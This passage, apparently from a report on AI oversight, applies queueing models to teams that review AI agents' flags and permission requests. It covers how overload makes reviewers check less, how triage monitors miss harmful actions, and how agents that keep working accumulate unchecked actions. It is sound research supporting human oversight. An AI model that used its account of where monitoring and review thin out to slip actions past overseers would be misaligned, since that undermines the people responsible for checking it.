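In SARC, when a person refuses a request, the agent makes a new plan, which may lead to another request. A timeout ends the agent's whole run, but the company still needs what it was buying, so somebody will probably restart the task. The table shows the results with two reviewers if every timed-out request returns at random among the new ones. It uses the version in which the timeout clock stops when a review begins.

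| New requests an hour | Refused, no retries | Requests an hour with retries | Refused, all retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7% | 19.9 | 9% |
| 20 | 10% | 23.4 | 14% |
| 22 | 12% | 28.5 | 23% |

At 18 new requests an hour, retries have little effect. At 22, they almost double the share of requests refused, even though the reviewers could in principle handle 24. At 24 or more, the number of retries grows without limit.

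Retries cause more trouble when they arrive together. In Besanson's sample specification, the managers work from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays. Someone is on call at other times, and the software refuses requests if that person is unavailable. Suppose 30 tasks that failed overnight restart at 9:00. Two reviewers can finish about four requests in ten minutes, so most of the 30 would time out again. If the software held the requests overnight instead, the managers could work through them in order, and each request would enter the queue only once.

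A company can also slow the agents down before requests time out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum review load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

### No data from real reviewers

Besanson assumes Poisson arrivals and exponential review times, but offers no data from real reviewers to support either assumption. Besanson states that the evaluation is a computer simulation, and its curve of waiting times comes directly from the Erlang C formula. *Operating Imperfect AI* also assumes exponential review times, along with identical experts, in its model of escalated AI tasks, so the two papers' agreement is not evidence that real review times are exponential.

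Small errors in these inputs can reverse the result. If reviews take six minutes, as in Besanson's simulation, and two reviewers receive 18 requests an hour, the mean wait is 26 minutes instead of 6.4, and the team fails the test. The number of agents matters too. If the 18 requests came from six agents that each asked three times an hour while working and then stopped to wait, a finite-source model would give a mean wait of about one minute.

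A short review also doesn't show that anyone has thought about the request. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 47.7 percent believed they read agents' permission requests carefully. They were describing their own habits in supervising their own agents, so the figure may not apply to a dedicated review team. But hasty reviews, like quickly dismissed alerts, would make a team look overstaffed.

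Companies could collect better inputs fairly easily. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises them to record how long reviewers take to get the evidence they need and how often reviewers approve a request without looking at it. It also advises converting any flag rate into an expected number of cases for people to review.

Even rough inputs can reveal a serious shortage. Besanson's sample specification assigns all checks on new suppliers to one person, who needs an average of 30 minutes for each and has a four-hour window. The simulation's settings imply about seven new suppliers an hour. At that rate, the checks would keep about 3.5 people fully occupied, so one person's queue would keep growing whatever the distribution of review times.

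## Models in which reviewers check less when the queue grows

Besanson's test assumes that a manager spends as long on a purchase order when twenty others are waiting as when none are. But reviewers who fall behind can catch up by checking less. In the queueing model in *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), this can be the best response to a backlog, even though the errors reviewers miss come back later as extra work.

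### Faster work and a longer queue

In the model, tasks arrive at random and wait for a single team. The team can do a task by hand, or an AI system can draft it with almost no human effort and a reviewer checks the draft. Longer checks catch more errors, though each extra minute catches fewer than the last. If the reviewer misses an error, the team spends more time fixing it, which Bartolucci and Vivo call rework. They count the review and any rework as the task's service time, T.

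The mean wait then follows from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a result from the early 1930s:

mean wait = λ · E[T²] / (2(1 − ρ))

E[T²], the second moment of the service time, is the average of the squared task times. It equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so a few very long tasks can make it large even when the mean is small. The formula applies to one server and allows any distribution of service times, whereas Erlang C requires an exponential one.

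Suppose one task arrives every two hours on average. By hand, each takes an average of one hour, with a squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean) of 0.25. The second moment is 1.25 and the team is busy half the time, so

mean wait = 0.5 × 1.25 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.63 hours

With AI, a reviewer spends 12 minutes on each draft, and 5 percent of drafts lead to eight hours of rework. The mean falls to 0.2 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.6 hours, and the team is busy only 30 percent of the time. But the second moment is 0.95 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 8.2² = 3.4, and

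mean wait = 0.5 × 3.4 / (2 × 0.7) = 1.21 hours

The team does 40 percent less work per task, yet tasks wait almost twice as long before anyone starts on them.

The square in the formula comes from the time left on the task in progress when a new task arrives. The new task has to wait for that task to finish and for the tasks in line ahead of it. By Little's law, λW tasks are in line on average, where W is the mean wait, and they take ρW to finish. On a graph of the time left on the task in progress, each task adds a triangle that starts at height T and falls to zero over a time T, so its area is T²/2. With λ tasks an hour, the average height of the graph is λE[T²]/2. Therefore W = ρW + λE[T²]/2, which rearranges to the formula.

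In the example, the average time left on the current task is 19 minutes by hand and 51 minutes with AI. The 5 percent of tasks that need rework take up 68 percent of the team's working time, so a task that arrives when the team is busy usually waits behind one of them.

AI shortens the wait only if it makes E[T²]/(1 − ρ) smaller. Whether it does depends on how busy the team is:

| Tasks an hour | Utilisation by hand | Mean wait by hand | Utilisation with AI | Mean wait with AI |
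|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 13 min | 15% | 30 min |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38 min | 30% | 1 h 13 min |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2 h 30 min | 48% | 2 h 37 min |
| 0.9 | 90% | 5 h 38 min | 54% | 3 h 20 min |
| 1.2 | Overloaded | Grows without limit | 72% | 7 h 17 min |

The two waits are equal at about 0.81 tasks an hour. Below that rate, a team working by hand already has enough spare time that saving more hardly matters, and the long cases have the most effect on the wait. Above it, the time saved keeps the team away from overload. Bartolucci and Vivo find the same pattern in a milder example, with half-hour reviews and a 15 percent chance of rework, where the waits are equal at 0.76 tasks an hour. They also prove that if all tasks are alike, splitting them between the two methods never gives a shorter wait than using the better method alone.

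The effect depends on two features of the model that a manager could change. First, nobody puts rework aside to check a new draft. If rework comes back as a separate job and reviewers always interrupt it for new drafts, the mean wait for a review in the example falls from over an hour to about 40 seconds. Second, the whole team works on one task at a time. If two people work separately on twice as many tasks, one can keep working through the queue while the other is stuck on a long repair. For this case, the approximation that Gans and colleagues give for teams gives a mean wait of roughly 13 minutes by hand and 17 with AI.

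### When it pays to check less

So far, every draft has had the same 12-minute check. Bartolucci and Vivo next let the reviewer glance at a draft, judge the probability p that it contains an error, and choose how long to check it. The reviewer picks the time r that minimises

θr + K · p · exp(−κr)

Here θ is the cost of the delay that an hour of checking imposes on other tasks, K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the delay. This gives a rule with two parts:

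check only if p > θ/(κK)

time spent checking = ln(κKp/θ)/κ

When the queue gets busier, θ rises. The reviewer then lets riskier drafts through unchecked and spends less time on the rest.

For example, suppose a missed error is as bad as losing eight hours of work, and every ten minutes of checking removes 63 percent of the remaining risk (κ = 6 per hour). If θ is 1, the reviewer checks every draft with more than a 2.1 percent chance of an error and spends 23 minutes on one with a 20 percent chance. If θ is 4, the threshold rises to 8.3 percent and the reviewer spends nine minutes on the same draft. Under this rule, the risk that remains in a checked draft equals the threshold. So the busier reviewer skips more drafts, and the drafts they do check are four times as likely to still contain an error.

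Bartolucci and Vivo set the penalty θ to the extra waiting that a small increase in the mean service time would cause. This grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)² if the arrival rate and the second moment of service time stay the same. Raising utilisation ρ from 50 to 80 percent multiplies that factor by more than six. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold for checking rises from 11 to 33 percent, so reviewers become less careful as the work becomes more dangerous. They caution that this does not always happen, because shorter checks change both the load and the second moment.

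The rule also treats K as fixed, although K is meant to include the time the team spends on corrections. An hour of rework delays other tasks as much as an hour of checking does, so this part of K should rise with θ. If rework by the same team were the only loss, θ would cancel out and the threshold would not change with the length of the queue. The case for checking less under pressure is therefore strongest when someone else bears the loss. That is often true in AI oversight, where a reviewer who approves a harmful action may not have to repair the damage.

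Reviewers may check less as the queue grows even if they are neither careless nor tired, as the Philadelphia nurses may have been when they slowed down. Every case still reaches a reviewer, so a log would show that a human had seen them all. In Wang and Rachev's model, by contrast, software uses a threshold that sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows.

Real people don't follow such a rule closely. In the experiments in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants gathered too little information when the queue was short and too much when it was long, which increased both errors and congestion. In another experiment, *What's in a Queue?* (2026), workers sped up when a new job had recently arrived, but their error rate stayed between 10 and 13 percent with no clear trend. Some of the time people save under pressure may therefore be slack. In the formula there is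 no slack, because every minute of checking reduces the risk.

### Whether AI can rescue an overloaded team

If a team receives more work than it can do by hand, its queue grows without limit, and AI can help only by reducing the total human time per task. Bartolucci and Vivo give two conditions. First, AI-drafted tasks must take less human time than tasks done by hand:

review time + chance of a missed error × mean rework < time by hand

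If a review takes 12 minutes, repairing a missed error takes eight hours and doing the work by hand takes one hour, then using the AI saves staff time only when reviewers miss errors in fewer than 10 percent of drafts. This limit does not depend on how fast the AI writes.

Second, the team must send AI enough of the work. If h is the mean time by hand, m is the mean human time with AI, and the team can do one hour of work per hour, the minimum share is

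(λh − 1) / (λ(h − m))

At 1.2 tasks an hour, the queue is stable only if the share of tasks going to AI exceeds 0.2/(1.2 × 0.4), or 42 percent. Just above that share, waits are very long. The mean wait is 35 hours if half the tasks go to AI, compared with just over seven if they all do. If arrivals exceed 1.67 tasks an hour, the queue is unstable even when every task goes to AI.

These conditions are easy to misjudge if somebody else does the rework. A manager who timed only the reviews in the example would conclude that AI had cut the work by 80 percent, when it had cut it by only 40 percent. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend tracking each task after it leaves the team to record whether it comes back. Only 5 percent of tasks do, so a short trial could easily miss most of the rework.

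Another way to relieve reviewers is to have a second AI system, a judge, screen the drafts first. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a judge that sends rejected drafts back to the AI that wrote them. If human reviewers are the bottleneck, screening increases the number of tasks completed, because reviewers see fewer bad drafts. But if the AI systems writing the drafts are the bottleneck, redoing a wrongly rejected draft takes time they could have used for a new task. Lin and Zhang show that the team should then screen less, even if the judge has time to spare, so whether a judge helps depends on where the bottleneck is as well as on its error rate.

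### Irregular arrivals

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula requires random, independent arrivals. Kingman's approximation, published in 1961, extends it to arrivals that are more or less regular than that:

mean wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (A + B)/2 × mean service time

A is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, and B is the same measure for the service times. For random arrivals A is 1, and the result is exactly the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. If tasks come in clusters, A is larger.

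In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, clustered arrivals reduce the disadvantage of AI, although Bartolucci and Vivo expect them to make it more severe. In the example with one task every two hours, raising A from 1 to 4 increases the wait by hand from 0.63 to 2.1 hours, but the wait with AI from 1.21 to only 1.6 hours. AI gives the shorter wait in this example whenever A is above about 2.6. This is because a cluster of tasks gives the team a lot of work at once, and AI reduces the average amount of work per task.

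The figures are rough because the approximation is most reliable near full utilisation. It also assumes the gaps between arrivals are independent. A blackout that triggers help requests from hundreds of cars over several hours breaks that assumption, and no single value of A describes those requests well.

### When review load outgrows the team

All these formulas describe a steady load. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, asks how long a team can cope if the load keeps growing. Naito's examples are patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can use AI to submit more and longer documents. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received about 2.7 times as many applications as in November, an increase that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

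The review load is the offered load again, submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If submissions grow by 20 percent a year and the time per submission by 10 percent, the load grows by 32 percent, because 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. Naito assumes that this growth compounds, while hiring adds the same number of people each year. The load overtakes the team's capacity after t years, where

t = [ln(s) + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

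Here s is the starting capacity divided by the starting load, a is the capacity added each year as a share of the starting capacity, and g is the yearly growth of the load. Because t appears on both sides, a planner has to solve the equation by trial and error unless a is zero. The table starts with a team that is busy half the time.

| Growth of load | Capacity | Load exceeds capacity after |
|---|---|---|
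| 30% a year | Fixed | 2.6 years |
| 30% a year | Grows by 10% of the original each year | 3.9 years |
| 30% a year | Doubled at the start, then fixed | 5.3 years |
| 15% a year | Fixed | 5.0 years |
| 7.5% a year | Fixed | 9.6 years |

Each doubling of the team adds 2.6 years, whereas each halving of the growth rate roughly doubles the time available. The two can work equally well over a few years, but only slowing growth is enough in the long run. The formula also overstates the time available, because waits become long well before a team is fully occupied. If the team in the first row can meet its service level only up to 80 percent utilisation, it has 1.8 years instead of 2.6.

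The mathematics is sound but depends on the assumption that growth continues. Naito has some evidence that submissions are increasing but none that each takes longer to review, and describes the capacity constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The assumption of slow hiring may also be too pessimistic if reviewers get better tools every year.

Naito proposes capping reviewers' hours and limiting what each person can submit. Software would count features such as pages and references to estimate how long a submission will take to review. For each submission beyond the limits, a verified person would have to give up some of their time. Naito offers compulsory waiting at an office as an example to show that this is possible, but does not recommend it, partly because it would be hardest on disabled people and on applicants in remote regions or poor countries. In Naito's simulation, the limit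 on submissions and the page-and-reference score together delay overload by a median of three years. This advantage disappears in most runs if people learn to get around the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two. The limit on submissions therefore looks like the more durable part of the plan.

For flagged AI outputs, the lesson about growth rates is more useful than the remedy. Naito's argument excludes places that control their own volume, such as a hospital with a fixed medical staff. A company that reviews its own AI agents has similar control, because it can run fewer of them. If it capped reviewers' hours and let the number of agents keep growing, reviewers would check a shrinking share of the flags.

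### What happened when code submissions doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed. The company reached the goal in ten months. Total volume tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

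| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

These figures fit the prediction that people check less under load. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of detailed checking per reviewer therefore barely changed, and most of the extra work received a lighter check or an automated one.

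Lighter checking can also hide an overload, as the company's waiting times show. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from the first piece of code to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests came back down only because fewer of them received detailed human review.

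It is harder to say whether congestion caused the change in checking. The company introduced automated reviewers and, later, automatic approval for some changes. AI coding tools also improved during the study, and in Bartolucci and Vivo's model a safer draft deserves a shorter check even when there is no queue. The study by He and colleagues reports company-wide trends in reviewing and does not estimate how much the extra load contributed to them.

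The data support the prediction about rework less well. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slow one, because people undo a change only after they notice a problem, and many defects take time to surface. The prediction gets some support from He and colleagues' estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. However, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code, and only the second would count as rework in the model.

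*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar decline in human attention in leading open-source AI projects, where human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code as output grew. The rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure of care, since a reviewer can read closely and find nothing to say, but reviewers probably did pay less attention to each line after so large an increase in code.

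### Patent examiners with less time

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) gives stronger evidence on how shorter checks affect decisions. It uses data on more than a million applications that the US patent office decided between 2002 and 2012. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on each application. Most promotions to a higher pay grade cut the time allowed by 10 to 15 percent, because the office expects senior examiners to work faster.

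Frakes and Wasserman followed the same patent examiners as they were promoted. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners do not simply get the easier cases. Some promotions left the time allowance unchanged, which helped separate the effect of time from that of promotion itself. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. When their time was roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

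More grants could mean that experienced examiners had stopped rejecting good applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the same inventions were also patented in Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application. After promotions cut examiners' time, the inventions they approved were less likely to be patented there, which suggests that more of the patents they granted were invalid. This is a better test of quality than undone code changes, because a second set of examiners judged each invention.

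The examiners had less time because of an office rule, not a backlog of applications. The study shows that losing time can push mistakes in one direction, but not that a longer queue makes people check less. An examiner who can't give reasons for a rejection has to grant the patent, so approval is the easier decision when time runs out. A reviewer of AI agents who can approve an action with one click but must explain a refusal would be under the same pressure. A company could reverse that pressure by requiring a written reason for each approval, although each review would take longer.

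## Which assumptions hold for AI review queues and which fail

Erlang C's assumptions fit a nursing home at night much better than they fit a team that reviews AI agents. The table compares the two on six of these assumptions. Demand counts as fixed if neither the length of the queue nor the organisation's own settings change how many cases arrive.

| Assumption | Hospitals and nursing homes | Automated systems that call on staff | Models of AI oversight |
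|---|---|---|---|
| Known arrival rate | Roughly true of night calls; on wards, it depends on the patients present | Rarely true, because thresholds, new models and emergencies change it | Besanson assumes it; Wang and Rachev let escalations vary with the AI's reliability |
| Independent arrivals | Mostly true, apart from shared causes such as a tea round | Untrue in the Waymo blackout and in OpenAI's hacking tests | Besanson assumes it; Bartolucci and Vivo offer a correction for clusters |
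| Stable service time | Roughly true of short night calls | Untrue of moderation, where some types of post take longer | Besanson assumes it; in Bartolucci and Vivo, reviewers check less under load |
| Fixed demand | True of most night calls; untrue on wards, where waiting patients stop calling | Untrue, because the company's software decides what reaches people | Besanson lets the escalation rule set the rate; Bartolucci and Vivo take it as given |
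| Identical staff | True of help with the toilet, untrue of medication | Untrue of moderators who work in different languages | Besanson assumes it; Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as one server |
| Correct answers | Nurses sometimes misjudge alarms | Untrue at OpenAI; Lykouris and Weng assume it for moderators | Besanson's formula leaves errors out; Bartolucci and Vivo count the cost of missed ones |

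Night calls come closest to meeting the formula's assumptions because the residents, tasks and carers change little from week to week. None of the AI cases meets all six assumptions, and each proposed model relaxes only some of them. Bartolucci and Vivo, for example, allow for mistakes but give the team a single capacity. They interpret this as the capacity of its scarcest members, such as senior reviewers, so hiring more junior staff might not increase it.

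### Three reviewers and six flags an hour

How much a false assumption matters depends on how close the team already is to its limit. Suppose three reviewers take 20 minutes per flag on average and receive 6 flags an hour. The offered load is 2 and utilisation is 67 percent, as at the alarm desk with three people, so again C = 4/9. The team can finish 9 flags an hour, 3 more than arrive:

share that wait over 30 minutes = 0.444 × exp(−3 × 0.5) = 0.10

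If the rate rises by 40 percent, to 8.4 flags an hour, utilisation reaches 93 percent and C rises to 0.877. The team now gains on the queue by only 0.6 flags an hour:

share that wait over 30 minutes = 0.877 × exp(−0.6 × 0.5) = 0.65

Planning from the average arrival rate can underestimate waits when the rate varies. Suppose that long quiet spells at 3.6 flags an hour alternate with equally long busy spells at 8.4, so the average is still 6. About 1 percent of flags wait over half an hour in the quiet spells and 65 percent in the busy ones. Because 70 percent of all flags arrive in the busy spells, the overall share is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.65, or 46 percent, while a planner who knew only the average would expect 10 percent.

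The 46 percent applies only if each spell lasts for weeks, because a queue near saturation takes days to settle. At 8.4 flags an hour, the long-run average is 12 flags waiting, which the team would need 20 hours to clear at a net 0.6 an hour. By a standard approximation, a queue that starts empty gets about halfway to that average in an eight-hour shift and takes about three days to get within 10 percent of it. At 6 flags an hour, the queue gets within 10 percent of its long-run average in two or three hours. If the busy spells last only a few hours, the team clears the queue during the quiet ones, and the share of long waits is somewhere between 10 and 46 percent.

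A burst of flags causes long waits even if the estimate of the average arrival rate is correct. If 60 extra flags arrive at once, the last one waits about 60/9 hours, or 6 hours and 40 minutes. Ordinary flags keep arriving, so the team needs 60/3 = 20 hours to clear the backlog, and about 110 of those ordinary flags also wait over half an hour.

Waits also grow when the other assumptions fail. If reviews take 28 minutes instead of 20, utilisation is again 93 percent, but the queue moves more slowly than it does with extra flags, and 71 percent of flags wait over half an hour. If a third of flags need the one reviewer who understands a particular system, and the other two reviewers share the rest, 27 percent wait that long. If one decision in ten is wrong and leads to another flag, 17 percent do. If one reviewer is off sick, the other two have exactly as much work as they can do, so the queue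 has no steady state.

### Staffing for an uncertain arrival rate

Call centres have to draw up their rotas before they know how busy a day will be. *Staffing a Call Center with Uncertain Arrival Rate and Absenteeism* (Whitt, 2005) treats both the arrival rate and the share of staff who turn up as random. It calculates the centre's performance for each combination of the two, then averages the results, weighting each by its probability. The 46 percent above comes from the same kind of calculation.

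In one of Whitt's examples, the offered load is equally likely to be 100, 110 or 120, and callers hang up after waiting about as long as a call takes. With the costs and revenues Whitt assumes, the best number of staff is 126. Profit falls more slowly above that number than below it, so it is safer to have slightly too many staff than slightly too few. Planning for the average load would work fairly well, and better than planning for the highest load.

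This reassuring result depends on callers hanging up. Whitt points out that without hang-ups, the queue is unstable at any rate above capacity, so the average cost is infinite if such a rate is possible. Flags don't hang up, so if the three reviewers faced even a 1 percent chance of a permanent rise to 10 flags an hour, their long-run average wait would be infinite. The length of the queue after a given time at that rate is a more useful measure. It would grow by one flag an hour, to 24 after a day and 168 after a week.

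Harrison and Zeevi (2004), in *A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models*, go further and ignore all variation except changes in the average rate. They expect a centre to be clearly overstaffed or understaffed most of the time, because managers can't adjust the rota finely once they see actual demand. They base this on conversations with people in the industry and acknowledge having no hard evidence for it.

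Their approach turns staffing into what economists call the newsvendor problem: a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many people will want one. An extra reviewer costs the same wage whatever happens but is useful only when the load exceeds the team's capacity. The company should therefore add people until

chance that the load exceeds capacity = cost of a reviewer-hour / cost of an hour of work left undone

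If leaving work undone costs ten times as much as doing it, the load should exceed the team's capacity only 10 percent of the time. If the load is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 people's work and a standard deviation of 6, the team needs 28 people.

Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010), in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show when this simple method is enough. If uncertainty about the rate exceeds the random fluctuation around it, the usual reasoning behind square-root staffing fails, while the newsvendor calculation is surprisingly accurate. Mathijsen, Janssen and colleagues, in *Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand*, give a rule that covers both sources of variation:

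c = a + β√(a + s²)

Here a is the average offered load and s is the standard deviation in load due to uncertainty about the rate. This uncertainty adds s² to the variance that the square-root rule already covers. If s is small, the formula reduces to the square-root rule. If s is much larger than √a, the safety margin is close to βs, so it grows in proportion to the uncertainty.

If the load is uncertain by 20 percent and β is 1, the staffing margin is 37 percent of the load for a load of 10, 22 percent for a load of 100 and 20 percent for a load of 1,000. Under the ordinary square-root rule, the margin for the largest team would be only 3 percent. Adding a fixed percentage to the load is a poor way to staff a team when the arrival rate is known, but it is roughly right for a large team whose rate is very uncertain. The percentage margin shrinks less with team size than under the square-root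 rule because a bad forecast affects the whole team at once.

*Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analysed calls to New York City's 311 information line in ten-minute intervals over 96 weekdays. The variance of the counts was much larger than a Poisson process would give, and it grew as the mean to the power 1.21. The safety margin should then grow as the load to the power 0.605, so a tenfold load needs four times the margin, compared with 3.2 times under the square-root rule and ten times under a fixed percentage. AI flags may not vary the way these calls do, so a company would have to estimate the exponent from its own logs.

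The combined rule also underestimates how many reviewers the team of three needs. Their load swings between 1.2 and 2.8, so s is 0.8, and adjusting for it raises the recommended number only from 3 to 3.15. But a fourth reviewer would cut the share of long waits from 46 percent to 5 percent. The rule approximates the load as if there were always enough staff, so it leaves out the backlog that builds up when there are too few. A small team should calculate the waits at each plausible rate, as Whitt does.

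### When a new model changes the rate

Call centres can learn from years of past calls, but an AI developer can replace the model behind every agent overnight. After that, the existing logs describe the old model. A new model may trigger fewer flags, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, or more. New uses also make old logs less relevant. If a company lets its coding agents manage servers as well, they may trigger kinds of flags that reviewers have never seen.

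Suppose an update raises the number of flags sent to three reviewers from 6 to 9.6 an hour. Together they can review only 9 an hour, so the queue grows by 0.6 flags an hour. After a week, about 100 flags are waiting, and a new flag waits about 11 hours for review.

A change in the flag rate also takes time to detect. At 6 flags an hour, a team expects 54 in nine hours, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the rate jumps to 8.4, the team gets about 76. The excess takes those nine hours to reach about three standard deviations, which is enough to rule out chance with some confidence. A manager who waits for that much evidence loses more than a full shift, so it is better to add reviewers before a major update and release them later if the flag rate doesn't rise.

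Wang and Rachev model a related problem, in which an AI system switches at random between periods of good and poor reliability. They note that retraining a system after its performance drops can take from hours to weeks. In the meantime, the review team can absorb the extra escalations only if it already had spare capacity. The three reviewers can absorb at most 50 percent more flags. Wang and Rachev also assume that the manager knows at once when reliability has dropped, whereas a real company may find out only after reviewers or users report mistakes.

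### Agents that stop and agents that continue

Some agents, like the purchasing agent in Besanson's example, stop and wait for permission. Others, like OpenAI's coding agents, keep working while people check what they have done. The two arrangements can produce the same number of flags when the load is light but behave very differently under overload.

Suppose 12 agents each trigger a flag once every two hours of work, or 6 an hour in total. If they keep working while they wait for a reviewer, Erlang C applies and the mean wait is 9 minutes. If each agent stops until a reviewer answers, the agents form a finite-source queue, like patients on a ward, and the mean wait is 2.5 minutes.

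If the company doubles the number of agents to 24, they can trigger up to 12 flags an hour, more than the team can handle. If agents keep working after a flag, the backlog grows by 3 flags an hour, or 72 a day. If they stop and wait for review, the queue stabilizes with a mean wait of 29 minutes. Reviewers are then busy 95 percent of the time, and an average of 7 of the 24 agents are waiting for an answer or under review.

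When agents stop to wait for approval, a shortage of reviewers reduces the company's output, which its managers will probably notice quickly. When agents don't wait, they keep working while unchecked actions pile up. Stopping is therefore safer where waiting does no harm, but it gives the company a reason to exempt more actions from approval to get its agents working again. Those exemptions would shorten the queue by reducing oversight.

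Agents can also ask a question and do other work while they wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person, each missing information it needs to finish its task. In each period, an agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. If an agent finds the answer itself, it withdraws its question.

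Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If p is the chance that the answer is in the records and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, the chance of success after k failures is

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

If there is a 60 percent chance that the answer is there to find (p), and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is (α), the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance falls to 21 percent for the second search and 14 percent for the third if the earlier ones fail, so at some point it makes more sense for the agent to ask a person. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. Giving agents more independent work can therefore increase the demand on the person who answers their questions.

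Wang and colleagues also prove that no policy based on each task separately is optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting. Neither a fixed priority score nor order of arrival is therefore ideal in general. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the optimum and 18 to 31 percent below that of three common rules. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with language-model agents doing purchasing tasks.

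These savings may not carry over to safety reviews. An agent can look up a missing specification, but it can't grant itself permission, so it has no good reason to withdraw a request for approval. The model also assumes a fixed batch of tasks and a person whose answers are always right.

### AI triage and the cases that nobody flags

A company can use a second AI system to sort flags before they reach people. This cuts the arrival rate, but it reduces reviewers' load by less because the system will mostly settle the easy cases. Suppose 6 flags arrive an hour, and half take a reviewer 5 minutes while the other half take 35, which gives the usual average of 20. If the system settles all the easy ones, reviewers get half as many flags, but their load falls only from 2 to 1.75.

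A planner who halved the arrival rate but kept the average review time at 20 minutes would expect less than 1 percent of flags to wait over half an hour. With the correct average of 35 minutes, Erlang C gives 11 percent. Comparing this with the original 10 percent understates the benefit of triage, because the original figure ignores how uneven the mix of short and long reviews was. Under Gans and colleagues' approximation, triage cuts the mean wait from about 14 minutes to 9.

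The triage system can also dismiss real problems. If it settles 3 flags an hour around the clock and 1 percent of them are serious, about five serious cases a week never reach reviewers. A second language model used as the filter may have the same blind spots as the first. Besanson advises against runtime checks that call another language model, partly because the second model is as unpredictable as the one it checks. Besanson prefers fixed rules for things such as amounts and identities. But many flags concern an agent's intentions or the meaning of a text, which such rules can't judge well.

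Harm that the monitor misses doesn't enter the queue either. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of harmful actions and the three reviewers start on 90 percent of its flags within half an hour. They then get to 72 percent of harmful actions in time. A fourth reviewer raises this to 79 percent, and no number of reviewers can raise it above 80. (Some of these cases will still go wrong because reviewers misjudge them, as OpenAI's staff did.)

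If a failing monitor misses half of what it used to flag, arrivals fall to 3 an hour and fewer than 1 percent of flags wait over half an hour. A manager who watched only waiting times would see an improvement. Nursing homes have less of this problem because a resident who needs help can usually press the call button, although some may be unable to.

### What carries over to AI review

Some queueing results still hold because they need very few assumptions. The most important is the stability limit: if flags arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the queue grows, regardless of the pattern of arrivals or how review times vary. Three reviewers who take 20 minutes per flag can't keep up with more than 9 flags an hour in the long run. To apply the limit, a company needs only the average arrival rate and the average time per flag, including any rework the same team does. The limit still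 applies when agents stop and wait for review, but they stay within it by doing less work.

Little's law is just as general, so a manager can still use it to check reported waiting times against the backlog.

High utilisation also lengthens waits in AI review queues, as long as arrivals or review times vary, which they do in all these cases. The exact wait at 93 percent utilisation depends on the details. Irregular arrivals increase the need for spare capacity, so Erlang C will often give too few reviewers for a team whose flags come in bursts. It can still show that a proposed team is far too small.

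Pooling reviewers also works for AI review queues, but it helps less when their flags come from the same AI model. Suppose two teams of three each receive 6 flags an hour. If they merge, the share of flags that wait over half an hour falls from 10 to 1.4 percent. If one team's rate then rises to 8.4 while the other's falls to 3.6, the merged team still gets 12 flags an hour, so its waits don't change. But if both teams review agents that run the same model, an update can raise both rates to 8.4 at once. The merged team then leaves 45 percent of flags waiting over half an hour, which is still poor, though better than the 65 percent for separate teams. A company gains most from pooling reviewers whose flags come from different models and different kinds of work.

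### Planning methods for unstable demand

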